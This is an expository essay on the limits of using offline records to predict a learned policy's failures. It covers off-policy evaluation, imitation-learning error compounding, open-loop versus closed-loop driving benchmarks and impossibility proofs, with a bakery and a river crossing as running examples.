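# Can offline data reveal a learned policy's out-of-distribution failures before deployment?

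## What can be learned about a policy from data it did not produce

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A driving model maps camera images to steering and braking, and a language model maps the conversation so far to its next reply. Developers now learn many such policies from data instead of writing them by hand, and they want to know where a policy will fail before they let it act. Usually they have only offline data, which are records that exist before the new policy acts in the world, such as logs of earlier drivers, doctors or models, and fixed test sets. They would learn more by trying the policy out, but trials cost money and can hurt people on a road or in a hospital. For these reasons, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) see great promise in using old records instead, as they explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a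 tutorial on learning from fixed datasets.

An earlier driver, doctor or model (the logging policy) chose every action in the offline data, and those choices helped determine which situations came next. A new policy makes different choices and so meets different situations, some of them rare or absent in the data its developers used to train or test it. Failures in these out-of-distribution situations are the hardest to find in advance.

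### A bakery and its books

Suppose a baker decides at noon each day whether to bake a second batch. For years she has recorded the weather, the loaves left at noon, her decision and the day's takings. She baked the second batch on about half the days. Someone then fits a rule to her records, and the resulting rule is to bake a second batch every day.

The state is the situation at noon, and the action is baking or not baking. A rollout is one run of the rule from a starting state to the end of the task, such as a month of twenty working days. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy is followed.

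When the baker worked from habit, the shelf was often empty by three o'clock, and the neighbours had learned not to come late. The new rule changes a single daily decision, and now there is always bread. After a few weeks people notice and more of them come in the afternoon, so the shop has queues of a length that almost never occurred in the years the books cover.

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) uses a queue as an example of how quickly old data stop resembling new conditions. In the standard model of a single server with random arrivals, if customers arrive at half the rate at which they can be served, fifteen or more are present about 1/33,000 of the time. If arrivals rise to 80% of the serving rate, that becomes about 1/28 of the time. A 60% increase in arrivals therefore makes this level of crowding more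 than a thousand times as common, and the factor grows without limit for longer queues.

### Three separate unknowns

Predicting how a policy will perform requires knowing which situations will arise, what the policy will do in them, and what will happen as a result.

A tester can easily find out what a learned policy will do, because the policy is a program and she can run it on any input she can construct, as often as she likes. For example, she can invent a snowy noon with forty loaves left and a street fair outside. The limits are practical. She has to think of the case, and if the policy works from camera images, she has to produce a convincing image of it.

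Offline data cannot show how the world would have responded to an action that nobody tried. If a baker sometimes makes a second batch, her books record the takings on days with one and days without, but never both for the same day. Levine and colleagues describe learning from fixed data as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the record must at some point depart from it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) adds the problem of unobserved confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose the baker made second batches mostly on days when she had heard that a coach party was coming. Her books would show those batches selling out, and an evaluator who relies on those figures alone would expect the same from a policy that makes a second batch every ordinary Tuesday.

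Which situations will arise depends on both of the others. The policy acts, the world responds, and the result is the next state, to which the policy responds in turn. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ as a product, here over $H$ steps:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $T$ gives the probability that the environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The developer can inspect $\pi$ but knows $T$ only from the actions the logging policy tried.

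### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to use a recording is an open-loop test, which compares the policy's outputs with the recording without letting them affect what happens next. In the bakery example, this means applying the rule to each recorded noon and counting how often its output matches the baker's decision. In a closed-loop test, the policy's outputs determine the next situation, either in a simulator or in the world.

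The difference matters most in driving research, where both kinds of test are common. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that an open-loop test scores a policy on the expert's states, while a closed-loop test scores it on the states the policy itself reaches. An open-loop test can therefore miss small errors that compound when the policy drives. It also penalizes a path that differs from the human driver's but is just as good, and it can reward a model that relies on the car's current motion and makes little use of information about the road. Closed-loop scores are imperfect too, because they depend on the details of the simulator and of the software that turns a planned path into steering.

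Open-loop scores can still be useful, though how useful depends a good deal on the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on two benchmarks, NAVSIM, which scores planned paths against real driving logs, and Bench2Drive, which lets the model drive in a simulator. Earlier work had found that distance from the recorded path alone does not reliably predict closed-loop driving performance. NAVSIM's combined score, which includes progress and safety, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. However, only eight methods had complete results on both benchmarks, and some of them ranked differently on the two. NAVSIM's collision component, which a safety reviewer might look at first, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. Very cautious models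 ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points in the simulator for driving slowly and running out of time.

Open-loop scores are a less reliable guide to how a policy handles dangerous events. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, cites a closed-loop test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a rule-based planner. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to that test. The 0.90 figure therefore applies only to ranking models by average performance, not to identifying the situations in which one of them will crash.

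### Reweighting the record

Statisticians have a more ambitious use for old data. Instead of asking whether the new policy agrees with the record, they try to estimate how well it would do if it were in charge. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation: estimating how well a new policy would do from data gathered under a different one. What they estimate is the policy's value, its expected total reward,

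$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is a number for how well step $t$ went (the day's profit, say) and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a single month at the bakery one can set $\gamma$ to 1 and simply add up the profits.

The expectation runs over rollouts of the new policy, and the books contain rollouts of the old one. The remedy is to count each recorded sequence more or less according to how likely the new policy was to produce it. That factor is the importance weight, the probability of the sequence under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy $\pi_\beta$. Written out with the product above, the starting chances and every $T$ appear on both sides of the division and cancel:

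$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The evaluator doesn't need a model of how the neighbours respond to fresh bread, because the recorded sequences already contain their responses. She multiplies each month's profit by its weight and averages the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected monthly profit. She needs to know the logging policy's probabilities, which nobody wrote down if the decisions were made by a human baker or doctor. The logging policy must also have had some chance of doing whatever the new policy will do.

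Suppose that both conditions hold perfectly. The baker tossed a fair coin every noon to decide whether to bake a second batch, and the new rule always bakes one. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, on each day she baked a second batch, and zero on each day she didn't. A month's weight is the product of its daily ratios, so it is zero unless she baked a second batch on all twenty days. The chance of such a month is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, and its weight is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

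Fifty years of books cover 600 months. Almost certainly none of them matches, in which case the estimated profit is zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 1,750 times that month's profit. These errors would average out over many bakeries, but that doesn't help an owner with only one. She would need about a hundred million months of records to bring the typical error down to 10%, even if every matching month earned exactly the same profit.

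The growth in the example of twenty coin tosses is general. The variation at each step multiplies, so the weight of a long sequence becomes unreliable. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow as $2^H$. It also shows that a popular fix, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, can still need a number of sequences that grows as $2^H$.

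Another fix drops the ratios for days after the reward, since Friday's baking cannot affect Tuesday's profit. Profit on the third day then needs a weight of only 8, but profit on the twentieth still needs a million, and a changed neighbourhood would show up in the late days. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this refinement does not always reduce the variance on tasks of fixed length, though they give conditions under which it does.

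If the recorded state contains everything that matters for what comes next (the Markov property), the evaluator no longer has to match whole months. She can weight single days by how often the new policy would meet their states, and Mehrabi and Wager note that the exponential growth then disappears. Whether the assumption holds depends on the particular record. In the bakery, what matters is how many neighbours have learned that there is bread at four o'clock, and the books don't record that. Two noons with the same weather and the same forty loaves therefore look identical in the books, even if the town's habits changed between them.

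### Where the logging policy never went

Coverage is the degree to which the offline data contain the situations and actions the new policy will produce. Mehrabi and Wager separate two requirements. First, in each state, the logging policy must have taken the new policy's actions often enough that the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the logging policy's stays below some fixed number. Second, the states must overlap, meaning that no state is vastly more common under the new policy than in the data. The queue meets the first requirement and fails the second, because the data may include every action but few crowded shops. Mehrabi and Wager's own method caps the largest weights, so it can work with less overlap between states, but it converges more slowly in the worst cases.

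Capping the weights does not help when there is no overlap. Suppose the rule calls for a third batch at three o'clock, which the baker never made. The ratio's denominator is zero, but the evaluator never divides by it because the records contain no such day. If the rule calls for a third batch every day, all recorded months get weight zero. If it calls for one only in some months, the estimate leaves those months out and may still look reasonable. The one warning sign is that the importance weights, which should average about one, fall short by the share of months that are missing, but it takes a large dataset to distinguish this shortfall from chance. More data from the same baker will not supply the missing months. An analyst can fit a curve to the existing days and extend it to a third batch, but the estimate then depends on the curve.

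A good logging policy can also produce data with poor coverage. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested methods that learn from fixed data on simulated robot tasks. They conclude that off-policy evaluation can succeed when the dataset is large and the logging policy covered a wide range of states and actions, but that a fairly good logging policy may leave much uncovered because it is good. Careful drivers, for example, rarely record what happens when a car starts to leave the road. Wide coverage is not always enough either, since there is a proof that data can meet a reasonable standard and still leave a policy's value unknown.

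### No failures so far

Often the main evidence before a release is that the developers ran the policy on many test cases and saw no failures. The rule of three converts this result into an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, so zero failures in 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting operations without a death or complication, because a complication nobody has seen yet may still occur.

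The bound holds only for the distribution that the trials sampled. Drug regulators face the same restriction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the $n$ in the formula is the number of patients in the trial, and that analysts can also apply the rule separately to groups by age or sex.

The restriction matters a great deal in the bakery. Suppose the rule goes badly wrong whenever fifteen or more people are at the counter, and a tester checks it on 3,000 moments drawn independently from the old days. About nine times in ten, her sample contains no such crowd, so she reports zero failures and an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the old shop, where the rate is one in 33,000, but in the shop that the rule creates, the rate is one in 28, about 35 times her bound. Testing 30,000 moments would make the bound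 ten times tighter and more misleading, unless she happened to draw one of the rare crowds and investigated it.

Independence is a condition too. Three thousand frames from one afternoon's video are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### What counts as offline evidence

Under the definition above, offline evidence includes logs, fixed test sets, and a new policy's outputs on recorded or invented inputs, as long as those outputs don't affect what happens next. Newly collected data also counts if it comes from a fleet that runs a new driving model in the background while humans steer. Data from a supervised road trial or a limited release doesn't count, because the policy's actions affect which situations it encounters.

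Simulators built from recorded data are a borderline case. The policy drives in closed loop, so its own actions determine which states it reaches, but the simulator's responses come from the logs or from a model fitted to them. In the simulator of *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the car sees newly generated views from wherever it has driven, while all other road users follow their recorded paths and do not react to it. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may not slow down. Other simulators use a learned world model, a network that predicts how the scene will continue. Guan and colleagues warn that such a model can look plausible and still miss rare interactions or the effects of the car's own behaviour. Where the logs contain few examples, the model's prediction of what follows an untried action is a guess, even if the generated video looks as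 sharp as a recording.

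## Driving models that match recorded steering and still leave the road

Researchers who taught vehicles to steer found early on that training data can lack situations the vehicle will meet. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described a neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range reading into one of 45 steering directions. This first version did not learn from a human driver. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road scenes because collecting enough real ones in varied conditions would have been difficult. The program that drew the scenes had nearly 200 settings, including the van's position relative to the middle of the road, so the training set could include off-centre views.

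On new artificial scenes, the network came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It also drove several miles of simulated road without straying, a test Pomerleau considered more informative. It then steered the real van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove. He foresaw that the recordings would contain hardly any examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because a competent driver keeps the van in the middle. He could identify this problem from the planned collection method, without first training a network and watching it fail.

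Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, dealt with the problem by creating the missing views. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned up to 6 degrees from its true heading. The driver had not provided steering directions for these new images, so Pomerleau calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road it had not trained on.

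Pomerleau could use this method because he already knew the camera's height above the ground and what a driver should do when the van is a metre too far to the right. Shifting an image cannot show how a cyclist would react if the van cut in front of him.

On a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau examined its internal weights and found that it relied heavily on the ditch, because the road itself was hard to distinguish from its surroundings. The ditch had been on the right throughout training, so agreement with the recorded steering could not show whether the network was following the road or the ditch. Mirror images of the same recording might have exposed the difference, but only if someone had thought to make them. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks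 for Autonomous Navigation* that, in artificial scenes, a network trained on gentle curves similarly failed at a sharp one.

### From one error in a thousand to ten lost steps

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage that missing recovery data can do. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a drive has $H$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (off the road). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, measured on the situations that the expert reached. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the drive, which is what an open-loop test estimates.

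Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the recordings guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the policy pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes $H-t+1$ steps in all. The expected extra cost is then at most

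$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon .$$

If a policy has an error rate of 0.001 on a 100-step drive, and each mistake affects only one step before the car carries on normally, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1 steps per drive. The bound allows an expected loss of up to 100² × 0.001, or 10 steps. A policy can lose that many if all its mistakes come at the first step, because an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of going wrong at the start and losing the whole drive. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the car never gets back to the road, it leaves the road on about one drive in ten and loses an average of about 4.9 steps per drive, which is 49 times the loss expected from the error rate alone.

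The bound describes a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the length. A policy that agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded frames might lose 0.1 steps per drive or 10, depending on whether it can recover from a mistake, and recordings of good driving contain little evidence of whether it can. Pomerleau's 1989 network missed the correct direction by more than two units on about one in ten artificial scenes and still drove for miles. It had probably learned to steer back from off-centre positions, so a slightly wrong turn at one image did little harm by the next.

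### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect the missing recovery data, which they called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
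4. The developer repeats the second and third steps for a number of rounds, then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also drive part of the time, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with situations that later policies never reach.

This procedure is meant to find a policy with a low error rate in the situations the policy itself creates. If that rate is $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get the car back to the middle of the road in about three steps, $u$ is about 3. In the example with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this lowers the bound from 10 to 0.3. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, so $u$ can be as large as $H$,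 which removes the improvement.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy of this kind, up to an additive constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The proof assumes that some policy in the class can imitate the expert well on the accumulated data. It also makes technical assumptions about the training loss, and its simplest form assumes unlimited driving in each round.

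The developer does not know how the environment will respond to every action, so the only way to find out which situations the policy will reach is to run it. The error rate in the improved bound depends on those situations, so it cannot be estimated from the expert's recordings alone, however many there are. Measuring it on a real road requires someone to sit in a car steered by an unfinished policy.

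Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and a bad turn can send the kart over the edge. A person demonstrated how to steer, and each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

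In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings did not show how to get past one from right beside it. The policy trained on them often left Mario stuck in that position. With DAgger, Mario covered about 3,000 units of distance on average, on stages about 4,250 units long. These policies were linear controllers with far less capacity than a modern driving network, but a larger network trained on the same recordings would still have no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it.

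### Counting whole drives instead of frames

For years, researchers took these results to mean that imitation from recordings alone needs far more data as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is not always true. Their method is ordinary imitation with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to assign high probability to the expert's recorded actions. Language models train on the same loss. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that the reward lost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

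$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recorded drives. The number of steps does not appear.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, because $\log|\Pi|$ otherwise grows with the length of the task. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. If the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic requirement can return, and in the worst case DAgger-style interaction does not remove it.

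The proof suggests a better open-loop measurement than the error rate per frame. Let $\rho$ be the share of recorded drives on which the policy would disagree with the expert at least once. The reward lost in deployment is at most $R\rho$. With a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is driving, because the two drives are identical until the first disagreement. A tester can therefore estimate $\rho$ from recordings.

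Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, adding demonstrations reduces $\rho$ at a rate that does not depend on how long the drives are. Their result does not make a given error rate any safer. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps still allows $\rho$ to be as high as 0.1, which gives a possible loss of 10.

Suppose the policy matches the expert at every step of 3,000 independent drives held out of training. By the rule of three, $\rho$ is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so the loss on a 100-step drive is below 0.1 steps. This guarantee carries over to deployment if the starting conditions and the environment's responses stay the same, because a policy that always acts as the expert would also reaches the same situations. It is useful only when the developer wants an exact copy and exact agreement is possible, such as when the policy chooses a button in a game.

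Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between the learned policy and the expert did not grow with the length of the task when total reward was scaled to the same range. They caution that their theory may leave out practical difficulties, such as a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy.

### Small steering errors

Exact agreement is a poor standard for steering, so a tester has to check instead whether small errors stay small. A steering angle is a continuous number, and a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. By the strict definition, the policy therefore disagrees with the expert on every drive, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1 and the guarantee worthless.

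A policy's small errors on recorded data can become large errors in operation even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some of these systems, the error in operation of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data exceeds the best error achievable on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding the same random noise to the policy in every situation does not help.

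The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information for the learner to work out which system it is in. A policy that imitates them closely has to adopt some pattern of correction, which will destabilise one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable on their own, but it would match the recordings badly. In a simulation built on this idea, zero or random control did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end. An open-loop test would have ranked doing nothing below the policies that later failed.

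Simchowitz and colleagues constructed these systems to be hard, and their theorem does not mean that every car will behave this way. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous controls, and its losses did not grow with length. The theorem also has exceptions, including action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process whose spread can depend on the situation. Both did better than plain imitation in the simulation.

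Better data can also help. If the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, and the expert's smooth corrections keep the system steady, even simple imitation has limited compounding error. This gives some theoretical support to Pomerleau's shifted images, which spread the training examples across the road. Without such a spread, a system that is unstable on its own can make every method that learns only from expert recordings fail. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for two of these remedies, changing how policies act and how experts collect data, because, given the lower bound, a different training procedure alone cannot remove the problem.

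### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also fails when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, for example because a small network in the car has to imitate a much larger one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that letting the learner act has a separate benefit in this case.

Suppose an expert driver sometimes passes a parked van with one metre to spare and sometimes with two. Both choices are equally good, but the reasons behind them are too complicated for the small network to represent. The network therefore cannot copy the choices, but it may be able to represent their value, which is the total reward expected after each action if the expert drives from then on. Viano and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called OVI, which lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do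 in the situations that arise, and trains the learner to match the expert's total reward without copying every choice.

OVI can provably succeed when the learner can represent the expert's value function, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. With recordings alone, this assumption is not enough, because the data any method needs can grow with the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's policy. Some value-based methods can fail even with unlimited recordings. In experiments with small simulated tasks, OVI's advantage over plain imitation and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The proof is less practical than the experiments, because its limit on the number of questions to the expert grows with at least the fifth power of the task's length.

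A low agreement score can therefore mislead a tester as much as a high one. The small network may steer differently from the recording at every parked van and still drive just as well.

### Distance from the recorded path

These theorems show what can happen, but they do not measure how well open-loop scores predict how actual models drive. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues noted that offline results for camera-based driving models may not explain how well the models drive. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) cites their work as a reason to run closed-loop tests in simulators such as CARLA.

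The usual open-loop score at the time was the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, either averaged over the plan or measured at its end. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, which compares NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, reviews two results that reduced confidence in this score. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between these distances and closed-loop driving quality. In the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the entry with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed loop.

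The other result came from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives on which many developers had reported their models' scores. Li and colleagues gave a simple network only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic, and it matched the best published open-loop results. A car in a recorded drive usually continues much as it was moving a moment before, so a plan that extends its current motion ends up close to the human's path. Such a network would also continue through a red light, but those few seconds hardly affect an average over hours of ordinary driving.

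The comparison study repeated the test with seven newer models and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. A useful measure would have a correlation near −1, because lower error should go with a higher score. The figures in the study's table give a correlation of about −0.14 instead, and leaving out the weakest model changes it to +0.37, which has the wrong sign. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but at any of these values path error is little help in choosing between them. One model, UniAD, had the lowest path error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

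### Scoring what the plan would do

NAVSIM asks a more useful question about each plan: what would happen if the car followed it for four seconds while everyone else moved as recorded? The original version of its score is

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. A clear failure on either reduces the whole score to zero. The remaining terms reward keeping a safe time gap to a possible collision ($TTC$), making progress ($EP$) and driving comfortably ($C$). A plan that differs from the human's but is equally safe can now get the full score.

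The table shows how well each measure ranked models by closed-loop driving score in the same study. A perfect ranking would give −1 in the first row and 1 in the others.

| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded path | 7 | −0.36 (about −0.14 from the printed data) |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
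| Staying on the drivable surface | 8 | 0.71 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |

The first row comes from an older scoring protocol and a different set of models, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but the improvement is large. The study also found that multiplying only the collision, drivable-surface and progress terms puts the eight models in the same order as the full score, and so predicts closed-loop rank equally well. That result may be specific to these eight models, since all of them scored 99.9 or higher on comfort.

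The correlation of 0.90 is also higher because it includes some much weaker models. Among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores, which a developer would most likely be choosing between, the rank correlation calculated from the printed figures is only 0.6.

SafeDrive, a model designed to avoid collisions, had the best collision, drivable-surface and time-to-collision scores of the eight models. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, making it the main example of a cautious model that lost ground there. The study attributes the drop to penalties for slow driving and timeouts, but the protocol it describes using for these eight models reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The penalties may therefore explain less of SafeDrive's drop than the study claims, and some of it may come from what happens after the first four seconds.

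The collision scores barely distinguish the eight models. All of them score between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM, yet they complete between 16% and 70% of Bench2Drive's simulated routes without an infraction. The tests differ by design. NAVSIM judges short plans from recorded positions, while each Bench2Drive route contains a difficult event and lasts long enough for the car to get into trouble. A reviewer who saw only the collision scores would have little warning of how often the cars fail on such routes.

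### What a better score leaves out

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods that improve driving models after their initial training, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that traces the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to two causes. The score rewards the wrong thing, such as staying close to one human's path, and the model's own driving produces camera images unlike those in its data. NAVSIM's score reduces the first problem considerably but the second much less, because the model still plans from the human driver's position and never has to deal with the results of its previous plan. Pomerleau's shifted images addressed the second problem by changing the data, but he used them for training, not testing.

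According to the survey, open-loop scores should serve only as supporting evidence and are especially weak for judging this later training, which is meant to improve how the model drives in closed loop.

Open-loop scores may be more reliable for comparing versions of one design. The comparison study describes work by researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, who trained a single family of models with increasing amounts of data and computing power. Within that family, open-loop loss and the closed-loop failure rate were related by a power law, which would let a developer predict the benefit of a larger version. The relationship did not hold across different architectures, and even within one family it predicts only how often a model will fail, not in which situations.

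The choice of protocol alone can shift a simulator score. Hydra-NeXt, one of the eight models, scores 65.89 under one Bench2Drive protocol and 73.86 under another, mainly because the two treat slow driving differently. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of Bench2Drive's scoring, notes that NAVSIM and Bench2Drive use similar thresholds for comfort, and that earlier work had not checked whether those thresholds still measure comfort inside a closed-loop simulator. If a model scores as comfortable on both benchmarks, the second result therefore adds little independent evidence. This does not undermine the 0.90 correlation, because the driving score leaves comfort out.

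Guan and colleagues recommend testing on at least one benchmark of real driving logs and at least one simulator in which other road users react. The logs provide real streets and traffic, and the simulator shows what the model does after its own mistakes.

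## A proof that good data can leave a policy's value unknown

NAVSIM evaluates a driving plan from positions that a human driver has already reached. Off-policy evaluation is harder because the new policy will reach different positions. Researchers have proved that this kind of evaluation is sometimes impossible, and that in other cases it would take more data than anyone could collect, even when the data meet a demanding standard.

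### Two towns with the same records

Suppose a delivery company's drivers have always crossed the river by the main road, and each trip earns a reward of 0.5. A new routing policy will send them down a side lane instead. In one possible town, the lane leads to an open bridge and the trip earns 1. In another, the bridge is closed and the trip earns 0. The two towns are identical in every other way.

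No driver has ever taken the lane, so both towns produce the same records with the same probability. An estimator is a procedure that turns records into a number. Given the same records, it produces the same number $x$ in both towns, although the new policy's true value is 1 in one and 0 in the other. For any $x$,

$$|x-1|+|x-0|\ge 1,$$

so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the towns. An estimator that uses random numbers does no better on average, and ten million more trips along the main road would not help.

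If the new policy takes the lane on only 1% of trips, its values in the two towns differ by just 0.01. An estimate of its average reward can then be nearly right even if nobody knows the bridge is closed. If driving onto the closed bridge gives a reward of -1,000 instead of 0, the difference rises to about 10.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a related result for deterministic environments, that a value computed from the records is guaranteed to be exact, whatever the rewards, only if the policy never takes an action that the records lack for that state. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the general case, that limited data leave many plausible environments that match the records but differ beyond them.

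### Features that connect the recorded to the unrecorded

The evaluator can only get further by assuming something that connects the lane to the roads on record. In machine learning, this usually means describing each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and assuming that values depend on the features in a simple way. The simplest choice is a weighted sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a).$$

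Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, $\phi_i$ are the features, and $\theta_i$ are the weights the evaluator has to find. Theorists call the assumption that such weights exist realizability. When it holds in a one-step task and the data vary enough in every feature, ordinary regression finds the weights, and its predictions are accurate even in situations that nobody recorded.

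Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether this still works in a task with $H$ steps. They made the generous assumptions that the features can represent the value of every policy exactly and that the data cover the feature space as evenly as possible, with no direction having less data than any other. (Formally, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is $1/d$, the highest possible.) They proved that any method can still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

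### Errors that double at every step

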